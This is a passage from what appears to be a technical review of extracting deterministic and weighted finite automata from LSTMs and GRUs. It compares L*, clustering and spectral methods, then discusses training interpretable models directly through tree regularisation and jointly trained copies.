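If the language is regular and every answer is correct, L* is guaranteed to find the smallest DFA. Its running time grows polynomially with the number of states, the size of the alphabet and the length of the longest counterexample.

### Finding counterexamples

Equivalence queries are the hard part, because a program can't compare a DFA and an LSTM on infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues instead compare the proposed DFA with a second automaton, which they make by dividing the LSTM's state space into regions. Each point in this space is a vector that joins the hidden state and the cell state. The division starts out coarse, and the program refines it only where a conflict shows that finer regions are needed.

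The program explores the two automata in parallel and checks them against the LSTM as it goes. If the LSTM and the proposed DFA classify a string differently, the string is a counterexample, and L* uses it to correct the DFA.

A conflict can also arise when two strings reach the same region but different states of the DFA. Because the DFA has no redundant states, there is some ending that makes it accept one string and reject the other. The program adds that ending to both strings and runs them through the LSTM. If the DFA and the LSTM disagree on either extended string, that string is a counterexample. If they agree on both, the region contains two vectors that the LSTM treats differently, so the program splits it.

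For example, in the two-state DFA that accepts strings with an even number of 1s, the empty string and "1" lead to different states. If the LSTM's state space is still one region, both strings fall in that region. The DFA and the LSTM both accept the empty string and reject "1", so no extra ending is needed to tell the strings apart, and the region is too coarse. The program separates the two strings' state vectors with a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for a boundary with a wide margin on both sides.

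When no conflicts remain, the program accepts the DFA. The DFA may still differ from the LSTM, because both automata could leave out the same behaviour. This happens easily early on, when both are very small. Weiss and colleagues therefore made the first split much finer than later ones and, for most languages, tested 100 random strings before accepting a DFA. Without these precautions, the program usually accepted the first DFA from L*, and average agreement with the networks was only 54 to 75%.

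### Extraction times and sizes

On networks trained on the seven Tomita grammars, the method found the correct DFA in under a second each time. These networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), so Weiss and colleagues also tested LSTMs on harder languages, which they made by generating DFAs at random. They set a limit of 30 seconds. The table shows the averages for languages with three symbols and ten-state DFAs, with agreement measured on random strings of 100 symbols:

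| LSTM size | LSTM accuracy | L* time | L* states | L* agreement with LSTM | k-means time | k-means agreement with LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 91% | 31 s | 67.8 | 88% | 53 s | 65% |
| 100 | 99% | 21 s | 23.4 | 99% | 63 s | 75% |
| 500 | 100% | 16 s | 10.0 | 100% | 251 s | 89% |

The largest LSTMs gave the smallest automata. They had learned the languages perfectly, so ten states were enough to describe their behavior. The smallest LSTMs made mistakes, and L* added states to reproduce them.

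The comparison may somewhat understate how well k-means can work. Weiss and colleagues tried at most 31 groups, and for the two larger sizes of LSTM the best number averaged about 28, so more groups might have helped. K-means did nearly as well as L* on GRUs trained on languages with five-state DFAs, and the researchers couldn't explain why it did so much worse on LSTMs.

L* becomes slow when a network has learned its language badly. In another test, with ten symbols and ten-state DFAs, LSTMs of size 50 reached an accuracy of only 74%. After 50 seconds the extracted automata had 116 states on average and agreed with the LSTMs on about 85% of strings. After 1,000 seconds they had 810 states, but agreement had risen only to about 90%. Few people would find an automaton that large easier to understand than the LSTM. The program spent most of its time building ever larger DFAs, not looking for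 counterexamples.

### Mistakes that test sets miss

Even when L* doesn't produce a readable automaton, its counterexamples can be useful. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses, and it classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. The extraction found "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", each in under four seconds. The LSTM accepted all three, though none contains an @ sign.

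The search for a DFA failed, however. After 178 seconds, L* proposed a 134-state DFA that did little better than guessing on the training strings, and the next round ran out of time. K-means also failed, producing an automaton that rejected every string. Testing random strings produced no counterexamples beyond the one valid address the researchers had supplied at the start.

Random search can be enough for simple languages. Mayr and Yovine proposed it in 2018 for answering equivalence queries, with statistical guarantees for the result. Weiss and colleagues found that it worked on all seven Tomita grammars, taking about 10 seconds on each. Random search is much less effective when the interesting strings are rare.

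The example language consisted of strings of letters and parentheses in which every parenthesis has a partner. A DFA can recognise this language only up to a fixed depth of nesting. Random strings seldom contain deeply nested, correctly matched parentheses, so in 400 seconds with an LSTM, random search led to a DFA that was correct to depth 3, while the refined regions led to one that was correct to depth 8. The same method exposed a mistake in a GRU that had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. The ninth search for a counterexample took about 11 seconds and found a string with unmatched parentheses that the GRU accepted.

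### When clustering does better

A later comparison favoured clustering. In *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*, Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) trained more than 3,000 networks of four kinds, including LSTMs, on the Tomita grammars and on languages of matched brackets. They extracted automata from each network with L* and with two clustering methods, k-means and the self-organising map.

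On the Tomita grammars, clustering and L* were about equally accurate, but L* sometimes gave far larger automata. Grammar 5 needs four states. Across ten random starting points, the largest automaton L* extracted from an LSTM for this grammar had more than 200 states, while clustering usually gave fewer than 10.

Dave and colleagues also stopped training some networks early, once they passed 85% accuracy on validation data. L* failed to extract valid automata from the LSTMs and GRUs trained on grammars 3 and 7, while clustering gave relatively stable results. On the bracket languages, the L* automata from LSTMs and GRUs often did worse than guessing. Dave and colleagues noticed that the outcome depended heavily on the first counterexamples.

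These results don't directly contradict those of Weiss and colleagues, who measured how often an automaton agreed with its network. Dave and colleagues measured accuracy on labelled strings and compared the automaton's number of states with that of the true DFA. By those measures, an automaton does well if it leaves out the network's mistakes. That helps to recover the language but not to explain the network, which an automaton with 200 states may describe more accurately than one with four.

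Network size may matter too. Dave and colleagues used very small networks, with at most five state values for each state of the true DFA, while Weiss and colleagues used networks with at least 50 units. Like Wang and colleagues, Dave and colleagues found that second-order networks gave the most stable automata.

### A simpler way to split the regions

Fitting a support vector machine for every split takes time. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud (2026), in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, replaced it with a flat boundary halfway between the two conflicting vectors. For vectors $h_1$ and $h_2$, they calculate

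$$z=h_2-h_1,\qquad b=-z\cdot\frac{h_1+h_2}{2}$$

and place any other vector $h$ according to whether $z\cdot h+b$ is positive or negative. If $h_1=(0,0)$ and $h_2=(2,0)$, then $z=(2,0)$ and $b=-2$. For the vector (1.5, 3) the result is 1, which is positive, so it belongs with $h_2$.

The extraction method was tested on 27 regular languages, including the Tomita grammars, using LSTMs with 16 units and a limit of 10 seconds. The extracted DFA agreed with the network on every test string for 25 of the 27 LSTMs and 23 of the 27 GRUs. Extraction was also faster than with support vector machines, though the evidence was stronger for LSTMs (p = 0.004) than for GRUs (p = 0.046). Starting from k-means clusters reduced the number of splits but saved no time overall, because the clustering took time.

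For languages with two symbols, the test set contained every string of up to 15 symbols. The search for counterexamples covered the same range, so perfect agreement on the test set does not show that the automaton and the LSTM agree on longer strings. Weiss and colleagues tested agreement on strings of up to 1,000 symbols.

One of the two failures involved an easily described language, the strings whose fifth symbol from the end is a 1. Any symbol a DFA reads could be the last, so it has to keep track of the last five symbols, which takes 32 states. The LSTM classified 99% of strings correctly, but when the extraction ran out of time, its DFA had 28 states and agreed with the LSTM on only 68%. The number of states in a DFA is therefore a poor guide to how easily a person can understand the rule.

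An extracted DFA can also have the right number of states without matching the grammar. The LSTM trained on Tomita grammar 5 had learned it badly, and about half of the strings it accepted should have been rejected. The DFA extracted from it had four states, as many as the correct DFA, but it agreed with the LSTM on 100% of the test strings, including those the LSTM got wrong.

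## What if the LSTM gives probabilities instead of yes or no?

Most LSTMs give probabilities, which a DFA can't copy. We could apply a 50% cut-off to a risk model's output and extract a DFA from the resulting yes-or-no answers, but the DFA would then treat a patient with a 51% chance of dying the same as one with a 99% chance. To copy such differences, the student has to output numbers too.

A weighted automaton combines the numbers on its transitions to give every string a value, such as a risk or the probability that a language model would produce the string. Eyraud and Ayache (2021) recount in *Distillation of weighted automata from recurrent neural networks using a spectral approach* that speech-recognition researchers were already extracting weighted automata from recurrent language models in 2012, because they needed models that ran quickly.

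### One matrix for each symbol

A weighted automaton with $r$ states consists of a start vector $\alpha_0$ of $r$ numbers, an $r\times r$ matrix $M_\sigma$ for each symbol $\sigma$, and an end vector $\alpha_\infty$. The value of a string is the product of these in reading order:

$$A(\sigma_1\sigma_2\dots\sigma_n)=\alpha_0^\top M_{\sigma_1}M_{\sigma_2}\cdots M_{\sigma_n}\alpha_\infty$$

Take strings made of a single repeated symbol, "a". Suppose half of them come from a source that stops with probability 0.5 at each step, and the other half from a source that stops with probability 0.8. The automaton can have one state for each source:

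$$\alpha_0=\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_a=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&0.2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \alpha_\infty=\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

The empty string has the value 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65. The values of "a" and "aa" are 0.205 and 0.0785. The chance that a string stops at the next step falls from 65% at the start to 59% after one symbol and 54% after two, because longer strings come mostly from the first source. The automaton's state therefore carries some information about the string's length.

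### Reading the automaton off a table

Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian (2018), in *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*, introduced a way to extract a weighted automaton using only the network's outputs. It is called spectral extraction and has four steps:

1. Choose a set of beginnings and a set of endings. Join every beginning to every ending, run the results through the network, and put the values in a table with a row for each beginning and a column for each ending. This table is part of the network's Hankel matrix, $H$.
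2. For each symbol $\sigma$, fill a second table, $H_\sigma$, in the same way, but with $\sigma$ inserted between the beginning and the ending.
3. Apply a singular value decomposition to $H$. This splits the table into components ordered by size. Keep the largest $r$ components, which gives two smaller matrices with $H\approx PS$.
4. Calculate the automaton from

$$\alpha_0^\top=h_{\text{row}}^\top S^+,\qquad M_\sigma=P^+H_\sigma S^+,\qquad \alpha_\infty=P^+h_{\text{col}}$$

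Here $h_{\text{row}}$ is the row of $H$ for the empty beginning, $h_{\text{col}}$ is the column for the empty ending, and the superscript $+$ marks the pseudo-inverse, which replaces the ordinary inverse for matrices that aren't square.

In the example, the empty string and "a" can serve as both beginnings and endings:

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}0.65&0.205\\0.205&0.0785\end{pmatrix}$$

The determinant is 0.65 × 0.0785 − 0.205² = 0.009. A one-state automaton multiplies the value by the same number for every extra "a", so its table always has a determinant of zero. At least two states are therefore needed. In general, the smallest number of states that can reproduce a function exactly is the rank of its full Hankel matrix, which is the number of linearly independent rows. If the rank is infinite, no weighted automaton can reproduce the function exactly. The rank would be infinite for an LSTM that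 gives 1 to any number of a's followed by the same number of b's and 0 to everything else.

The two components in the example have sizes of 0.716 and 0.013, but dropping the smaller one causes large relative errors on long strings. The resulting one-state student is close for the first three lengths, giving 0.649, 0.213 and 0.070. But it stops at the same rate however long the string is, and its value for a string of ten symbols is 26 times too low. Its values over all lengths also add up to 0.965 instead of 1, so they aren't a valid set of probabilities. Spectral extraction can't guarantee valid probabilities even when the network's own are valid.

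Eyraud and Ayache tested the method on 62 datasets, using teachers with two layers of 400 LSTM or GRU units. Forty-eight datasets were artificial languages from PAutomaC, a competition that used random automata and HMMs to generate its data. The other 14 were from SPiCe, a competition on predicting the next symbol in artificial data and in data from language, software and biology. They mainly measured how often the automaton and the network disagreed about the most likely next symbol.

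On the PAutomaC languages, disagreement averaged 26% when the network generated the beginnings and endings used in the table, and 34% when they were random. On the SPiCe data, it averaged 67% and ranged from 22% to 83%. Eyraud and Ayache write that disagreement was below 20% in a majority of cases, but their detailed results show this for only 21 of the 62 datasets, all from PAutomaC. These scores are the best from many settings, so they are somewhat optimistic. N-gram models, which predict the next symbol from the last few, did about as well on PAutomaC and better on SPiCe when trained on strings the network had generated.

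The best automata had about 175 states on average. For most networks, the component sizes fell steeply and then levelled off, which suggested to Eyraud and Ayache that the networks were close to finite-state machines. An automaton with only the large components usually did nearly as well as the best one. There were big exceptions, though. On one PAutomaC language, cutting the automaton from 100 states to the suggested 9 raised the disagreement from under 25% to over 80%.

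A fixed set of beginnings and endings can also leave out strings that matter. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud (2025), in *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from RNNs via iterative partitioning and spectral learning*, propose adding to the table whenever the automaton and the network disagree. They would look for these counterexamples by dividing the network's state space into regions, as in DFA extraction. The paper contains no experiments, so the algorithm's fidelity, running time and typical number of states are unknown.

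### States that predict almost the same thing

In *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019) extracted a probabilistic DFA, which always gives valid probabilities. Each of its states has a list of probabilities for the next symbol, including the chance that the string ends.

Weiss and colleagues adapted L* to handle probabilities. An LSTM hardly ever gives exactly the same probabilities after two different strings, so the original algorithm would create a new state for almost every string. Their version treats two strings as equivalent if none of the probabilities it compares differ by more than a tolerance, usually 0.1. It compares the probabilities of single symbols, given what came before, because the probabilities of long strings are all so close to zero that they would always match within the tolerance.

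With a tolerance, two probabilities can match a third without matching each other. For example, 0.40 and 0.56 may both match 0.48 but differ too much to match each other. The program has to split its groups of strings until every pair in a group matches and each symbol leads from a group to only one group. To search for counterexamples, it generates up to 500 strings from the LSTM and the automaton and compares the two models' predictions after every prefix.

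This worked on LSTMs that had learned three small languages. In one of them, the next-symbol probabilities depend on whether the numbers of 0s and 1s so far are odd or even. The extracted automata had 9, 5 and 4 states, the same as the true ones, and always gave the same most likely next symbol as the LSTM. Extraction took between 15 and 73 seconds. N-gram predictions differed from those of the LSTMs 12 to 19% of the time, since a model that uses only the last few symbols can't track whether counts are odd or even over a whole string.

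Ten LSTMs trained on SPiCe data were much harder to copy. For seven of them, the automaton grew to about 5,000 states, the limit that Weiss and colleagues had set. On a dataset with 60 symbols, extraction took 2.5 hours and the automaton disagreed with the LSTM on 59% of predictions, while an n-gram disagreed on 29%. N-grams did better on all six of the more realistic datasets. The n-grams aren't readable either, as the best ones had tables of 44,000 to 187,000 entries.

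The result can depend heavily on the tolerance. On one artificial language with 20 symbols, a tolerance of 0.1 led the program to accept an automaton with a single state, which makes the same prediction after every string. This tolerance was very loose, since the average probability of a symbol was about 0.05, and the automaton disagreed with the LSTM on 38% of predictions. With a tolerance of 0.05 and no cut-offs for rare strings, the program produced an automaton with 152 states, and the disagreement fell to 9%.

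Baumgartner and Verwer (2024), in *PDFA Distillation with Error Bound Guarantees*, instead limited the error in the probability of a whole string when copying recurrent networks trained on computer logs. On records of network traffic, tightening the limit from 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹⁰ enlarged the automaton from 14 states to 3,644. But the largest error on test strings was about twice as high with 3,644 states as with 1,493, probably because the search for counterexamples was more likely to miss mistakes in the larger automaton.

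A limit on the error in whole-string probabilities can also be too easy to meet. On file-system logs, an automaton with one state stayed within 10⁻⁵ of the network's probabilities because long strings have tiny probabilities. When Baumgartner and Verwer used the probabilities to detect abnormal logs, the network had an AUROC of 0.99, while the one-state automaton had 0.4, which is worse than guessing. A 14-state automaton reached 0.92.

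### Counting moves between clusters

L* also becomes slow when the alphabet is large, which rules it out for most text. In *Decision-Guided Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2021) went back to clustering the LSTM's state vectors, but kept every transition between clusters instead of only the most frequent ones. If the word "good" takes the LSTM from cluster 1 to cluster 2 three times out of four, the matrix for "good" has 0.75 in the entry for that transition.

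They chose the number of clusters by counting the LSTM's distinct output patterns, defined by which classes it rates highest and roughly how confident it is. On the ten SPiCe datasets, the automata agreed with the LSTM on 75% of predictions on average, and extraction took 54 seconds. The L*-style method reached 59% in 427 seconds. Treating each pair of successive clusters as one state raised agreement to 83% and extraction time to 342 seconds.

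The comparison isn't quite even. Zhang and colleagues report that their automata averaged 126 states over the SPiCe data and the three small languages. That is 78.6% fewer than with the L*-style method, which implies an average of about 590 states for that method. In Weiss and colleagues' own, longer runs, the automata averaged about 2,800 states, and agreement on the SPiCe data was 63%.

The student's probabilities can also differ from the LSTM's, because the end vector records how often each class was the LSTM's first choice within a cluster, not its average probability. If the LSTM gives "health" a probability of 60% for every member of a cluster, the student gives "health" a probability of 100% for that cluster. This may help explain one SPiCe result, where the automaton matched the LSTM's first choice 95% of the time but scored only 0.70 out of 1 for ranking the five most likely symbols,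 compared with 0.97 for the L*-style automaton.

Rare words are another problem in real text. In *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wei and colleagues (2023) estimate that about half of the roughly 20,000 words in a set of news headlines occur no more than twice. With 40 clusters, the data can fill only one or two of the 40 rows in such a word's matrix. Zhang and colleagues had earlier borrowed the missing rows from the most similar word. Wei and colleagues instead filled them with a blend of what the word does in similar clusters (weight 0.3) and staying in the same cluster (weight 0.7).

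The way the missing rows were filled greatly affected how often the automata agreed with the LSTM. On the headlines, which the LSTM had sorted into seven topics, agreement was 26% with zeros, 60% with equal weights and 80% with the blend. Making every word leave part of the weight where it was raised agreement to 82%, but the probabilities then matched the LSTM's less well. Running the LSTM on altered headlines to see more of its behaviour brought agreement to 84%.

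The table shows the main results. "Agreement" is the share of predictions in which the student and the network have the same first choice.

| Student | Data | States | Agreement | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral, Eyraud and Ayache | 48 PAutomaC languages | about 175 on average, with SPiCe | 74% | not reported |
| | 14 SPiCe datasets | | 33% | not reported |
| L*-style, Weiss and colleagues | 3 small languages | 4 to 9 | 100% | 15 to 73 s |
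| | 10 SPiCe datasets | 152 to 5,000 | 35 to 92% | 0.3 to 2.5 h |
| Clusters, Zhang and colleagues | 10 SPiCe datasets | 126 on average, with the small languages | 75% | 54 s |
| | News headlines | 42 | 77% | 256 s |
| | Toxic comments | not reported | 86% | 510 s |
| Clusters, Wei and colleagues | News headlines | 40 | 84% | 85 s |
| | Toxic comments | 20 | 94% | 315 s |

### Can anyone read the result?

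A reader can follow a string through a small probabilistic DFA. Baumgartner and Verwer drew their 14-state automaton for the file-system logs and used it to examine an abnormal log with the entries 17, 26, 26, 28 and 16. The first three transitions were very likely, but the fourth, for 28, was very unlikely, and the sequence 17, 26, 26, 28 never occurred in the training data. The drawing leaves out transitions with probabilities of 10⁻⁴ or less. An automaton with 5,000 states and 60 symbols would have 300,000 transitions, too many for a drawing to be useful.

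Spectral automata are harder to read even when they are small. In the earlier example, each state stood for one source of strings, and every number was a probability. One way of applying the spectral formulas to the same table gives

$$\alpha_0=\begin{pmatrix}0.68\\-0.004\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_a=\begin{pmatrix}0.33&0.02\\1.12&0.37\end{pmatrix},\qquad \alpha_\infty=\begin{pmatrix}0.95\\-0.31\end{pmatrix}$$

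Apart from rounding, this automaton gives every string the same value as before. But a weight of 1.12 can't be a probability, nor can a negative number, and neither state corresponds to a source. Infinitely many automata of this kind compute the same function, and the extraction does not select for one that makes sense to people.

After each symbol, a weighted automaton's memory is a vector with one number per state, much like an LSTM's hidden state, rather than a single state. In *Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks Through Spectral Learning*, Rabusseau, Li and Precup (2019) proved that weighted automata can compute exactly the same functions of symbol sequences as second-order recurrent networks with linear activation functions. A spectral student with 175 states is therefore equivalent to one of these networks with 175 units. It is easier to analyse mathematically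 because it is linear, but each symbol's matrix has 30,625 entries.

Automata built from clusters have more meaningful parts, since each cluster has a typical prediction and every transition weight is a proportion. Zhang and colleagues use this to explain how an LSTM classifies the headline "recipes for health roasted leeks". Before the word "health", 89% of the weight is on a state whose most common prediction is US news. The matrix for "health" moves nearly all of the weight to two other states. One receives 44% and predicts the health topic 94% of the time. The other receives 54% and predicts it 25% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that what the LSTM learned about the word agrees with human perception. This agreement makes the explanation plausible, but they chose a word with an obvious meaning and showed only three of the 42 states.

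Wei and colleagues summarise each word's whole matrix in an influence score, which is the average change the word makes to the predicted probabilities:

$$IS(\sigma)=\sum_i u_i\sum_j E_\sigma[i,j]\,(\rho_j-\rho_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is how often state $i$ occurs, $E_\sigma[i,j]$ is the weight of the move from state $i$ to state $j$ on the word $\sigma$, and $\rho_i$ is the average prediction in state $i$. Suppose two states are equally common and give the health topic probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. A word that always leads to the second state raises the probability by 0.8 from the first state and by 0 from the second, so its score for health is the average, 0.4.

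The highest-scoring words for health include "disease", "cancer" and "asthma", but also "crackers". Those for science and technology include "playstation" and "software", but also "climate". Such lists can reveal odd associations worth checking. But the score averages over every context, so it can't show that a word means one thing after "not" and another elsewhere. For a rare word, the score may also depend more on how Wei and colleagues filled the missing rows than on the LSTM's behavior.

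They did test some of these explanations on the LSTM itself. In the matrices, "exercise" pointed to health and "sports" to sport, although the two words have similar general-purpose word vectors. The LSTM gave "exercise helps her age swimmingly" a 98.9% probability of being about health. When they replaced "exercise" with "sports", the LSTM gave the sport topic a 92.7% probability.

In a larger test, they replaced the most influential word in each headline with a word that was close to it in general meaning but had a different matrix. This changed the LSTM's answer to a wrong one in 34% of cases, or 44% when the replacement was allowed to differ more in meaning, compared with 17% for ordinary synonyms. The matrices therefore contain information about the LSTM that general-purpose word vectors lack. Part of the gap may be because the ordinary synonyms were closer in meaning to the words they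 replaced.

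## Why not train a simple model directly, or an LSTM that is easier to copy?

All of these methods train an LSTM first, then look for a simpler model that behaves like it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people in fields such as medicine and criminal justice should train a readable model instead. If a simple model predicts well enough, nobody needs the network. If it predicts worse than the network, the two must disagree on some cases, so the simple model can't be a correct account of the network.

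Rudin writes that explanations "must be wrong". A copy that matched the network completely would make the network unnecessary, as the ten-state automata that Weiss and colleagues extracted from their largest LSTMs did. A copy that agrees with the network on 90% of cases gives a wrong account of the other 10%, and a user who doesn't know which cases those are can't rely on any of the explanations. Using a copy also means checking two models for faults instead of one.

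A copy that closely matches a model's predictions can still mislead, because it may use different features. COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that it depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin points out that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a copy could use race to imitate a program that doesn't. She prefers to call such copies "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

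### How often is a simple model good enough?

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models have to be less accurate, particularly when the data consist of meaningful variables. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet three rules based on age and past crimes are about as accurate. In Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from interpreting the results, finding mistakes in the data and correcting them.

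Hourly hospital records are less convenient for a simple model, because someone has to summarise them first. Rahman, Chang and Rubin (2021), in *Interpretable Additive Recurrent Neural Networks For Multivariate Clinical Time Series*, gave logistic regression and boosted trees six summaries of each variable, such as its mean, maximum and last value. They compared these models with recurrent networks that processed the whole series, including their own I-RNN. This modified GRU keeps a separate hidden state for each variable and adds up the variables' contributions at the end, so a doctor can see how much each variable raised or lowered the predicted risk.

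| Model | AUROC, treatment for unstable circulation | AUROC, death in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on summaries | 0.797 | 0.834 |
| Boosted trees on summaries | 0.848 | 0.844 |
| GRU-D, a GRU adapted to missing values | 0.860 | 0.849 |
| I-RNN | 0.862 | 0.846 |

On the first task, trends in blood pressure and heart rate matter, and the recurrent networks had an advantage, with the readable one doing as well as GRU-D. On the second, Rahman and colleagues found no real difference between the models, so a network would have been hard to justify. However, their ordinary recurrent networks had only as many hidden units as there were variables, and larger ones might have done better. An additive model also can't represent interactions, such as a fall in one measurement that matters only when another is low.

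Others object that a readable model isn't always available. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* states that such models can't adequately handle many real problems, and cites an argument that doctors are obliged to use whatever gives the best outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. *No silver bullet* objects instead that "interpretable" has no rigorous definition and that supposedly interpretable models need explaining too.

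A clinical study illustrates the second objection. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction in ICU Patients*, Karim, Kim and Jeong (2026) trained boosted trees directly on summaries of vital signs from 51,598 intensive-care admissions. The trees reached an AUROC of 0.803, but explaining them required SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the variables. The researchers didn't test an LSTM, so the result doesn't show whether one would have predicted better.

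### A better predictor or an account of the LSTM?

Papers on distillation often mix two aims. If the aim is a better simple predictor, the distilled student should be compared with the same kind of model trained directly on the data. In 2015, the distilled hospital trees did better than directly trained trees for one outcome but not the other. The distilled sepsis HMM did better than its directly trained counterpart at predicting death in hospital.

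A directly trained model cannot replace a distilled copy for understanding a particular LSTM, however accurate it is, because it contains no information about that LSTM. It can still serve as a baseline for fidelity. If it agrees with the LSTM as often as the copy does, the copy has probably captured little that is specific to the LSTM.

Soft labels should help a predictor most when true labels are few or noisy. Suppose a leaf of a decision tree holds $n$ patients, each with a 20% risk of death. A tree trained on the outcomes estimates the risk as the share who died, with a typical error of

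$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2\times 0.8}{n}}$$

For ten patients, this is about 0.13. A teacher that gives every patient a risk of 0.25 is off by 0.05, so it estimates the risk better than the outcomes do until the leaf holds 64 patients. A teacher that is off by 0.15 loses this advantage at about seven patients.

A teacher can also label sequences with unknown outcomes, which direct training can't use, but these extra sequences don't correct the teacher's mistakes. If one in ten recorded outcomes is wrong at random, the recorded death rate in the leaf will be about 26% instead of 20%, and a teacher trained on those records will tend to predict about 26% too. Copying that error makes a student meant for prediction less accurate.

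### Penalising networks that are hard to copy

Many different networks can predict a set of outcomes about equally well, and some of them may be easier to copy than others. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, looked for these with a method called tree regularisation. During training, they penalise a network if the decision tree that mimics it needs many questions:

$$\min_W\;\sum_n \text{loss}(y_n,\hat y_n)+\lambda\,\Omega(W)$$

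Here $W$ is all the network's weights, the loss compares its predictions $\hat y_n$ with the true labels $y_n$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. To calculate $\Omega(W)$, the program converts the network's predictions on the training data to yes-or-no answers, fits a decision tree to them, prunes it, and computes the average number of questions an input goes through to reach a leaf. If 60% of inputs reach a leaf after one question and 40% after three, the average path length is 1.8. Wu and colleagues preferred this to the total number of questions in the tree because a person only has to follow one path to work through a prediction.

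The difficulty is that networks learn by following slopes, and the path length has no useful slope. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves every yes-or-no answer the same, so the tree doesn't change. When an answer does flip, the tree can change abruptly. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second, small network to estimate the path length from the weights:

$$\min_\xi\;\sum_{j=1}^{J}\big(\Omega(W_j)-\hat\Omega(W_j,\xi)\big)^2+\epsilon\lVert\xi\rVert^2$$

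The estimate $\hat\Omega$ changes smoothly with $W$, so it can replace the true path length in training. The last term keeps the estimator's weights $\xi$ small. Each example consists of the main network's weights $W_j$ from earlier in training and the true path length for those weights. Wu and colleagues added examples from random weights and from networks trained without the penalty, and dropped old examples as training went on.

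This second network had only 25 hidden units and learned from about 100 examples, although its input could be more than 41,000 weights. That is far too few examples to learn how path length depends on the weights in general, but the estimate only has to be accurate near the current weights. In Wu and colleagues' plots, it followed the true path length closely.

They tested the method on GRUs, though it works with any recurrent network that learns by gradient descent, including an LSTM. They used three datasets. The first had hourly measurements from 11,786 patients with sepsis, and the second had records of 53,236 people with HIV. The third had recordings of 630 speakers, in which the network had to detect stop consonants such as "b" and "g". The table gives AUROCs with average path lengths in brackets. For sepsis and HIV, the path lengths are totals over several outcomes that the network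 predicted together.

| Model | Sepsis, ventilation | HIV, death | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree trained on the data | 0.851 (76) | 0.760 (62) | 0.867 (59) |
| GRU without the penalty | 0.878 (94) | 0.822 (67) | 0.962 (69) |
| GRU with a moderate penalty | 0.868 (54) | 0.818 (54) | 0.900 (28) |
| GRU with a strong penalty | 0.675 (26) | 0.758 (24) | 0.708 (17) |

On the two medical tasks, a moderate penalty shortened the trees with little loss of accuracy. For sepsis, the total of 54 is about 11 questions per outcome. On speech, the trees shrank more, but the AUROC fell by 0.062. With a strong penalty, the sepsis network did much worse than a logistic regression, which scored 0.824.

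These AUROCs are for the GRUs, not the trees that mimic them, so the comparison with the directly trained tree doesn't show that copying produced a better tree. The mimic trees agreed with their GRUs on 81% of test cases for death in hospital from sepsis, 90% for ventilation, 93% for death from HIV and 85% for speech. Rudin's objection about the remaining cases therefore still applies, even when the network is trained to be easy to copy.

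The penalty also depends only on the tree's length, so a tree that copies the GRU badly gets the same penalty as an equally long tree that copies it well. The trees appear to use only the current step's measurements, so whatever the GRU draws from earlier steps can only show up as disagreement between the tree and the GRU.

Still, the trees were useful to a sepsis specialist. He found the ventilation tree sensible because it used breathing rate and measures of oxygen and carbon dioxide. The tree for death in hospital gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk and others with organ failure a low one, which led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data. The trees were also fairly stable. On artificial data, seven of ten training runs with a strong penalty gave trees with the same structure, though the trees varied a lot with a weak penalty.

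Wu and colleagues' speech results also support training a simple model directly. A 25-state HMM, trained without a GRU, reached an AUROC of 0.913, slightly better than the GRU with the moderate penalty. A hybrid in which a penalised GRU corrected an HMM's predictions reached 0.929 with an average path length of only 10. Most of that performance could have come from the HMM, and the tree describes only the GRU's corrections.

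In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) extend the method to tasks where no single small tree fits. They divide the inputs into regions that experts already recognise, such as surgical and non-surgical patients, and penalise the network for needing a large tree in any region. They call distilling an ordinary network into a simple model "somewhat ill-posed", because ordinary training does not reward a network for being simple enough to copy.

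### Training the simple model inside the network

A more direct approach is to train the network and its copy together. Babiker, Kim and Goebel (2021), in *DISK-CSV*, did this with LSTMs and other networks that classify text. Their copy has one vector for each class. To classify a text, it averages the vectors of the words and chooses the class whose vector points in the most similar direction. The LSTM and the copy share the word vectors, and training minimises

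$$L=L_{\text{LSTM}}+\lambda_1\big[1-\cos(\bar x,v)\big]+\lambda_2\big[1-\cos(h,v)\big]-\lambda_3 D$$

Here $L_{\text{LSTM}}$ is the LSTM's ordinary loss, $\bar x$ is the average word vector, $h$ is the LSTM's last hidden state, and $v$ is the vector of the class the LSTM predicts, after a tanh. The two cosine terms pull this class vector towards the text and the hidden state. $D$ measures how far apart the class vectors are, so subtracting it favours class vectors that are further apart.

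| Test accuracy (%) | Film reviews | News topics | DBpedia categories | Nurses' phone notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM trained alone | 74.5 | 87.2 | 69.1 | 60.1 |
| LSTM trained with the copy | 74.7 | 87.5 | 85.9 | 67.1 |
| Copy | 79.1 | 90.1 | 92.8 | 71.7 |

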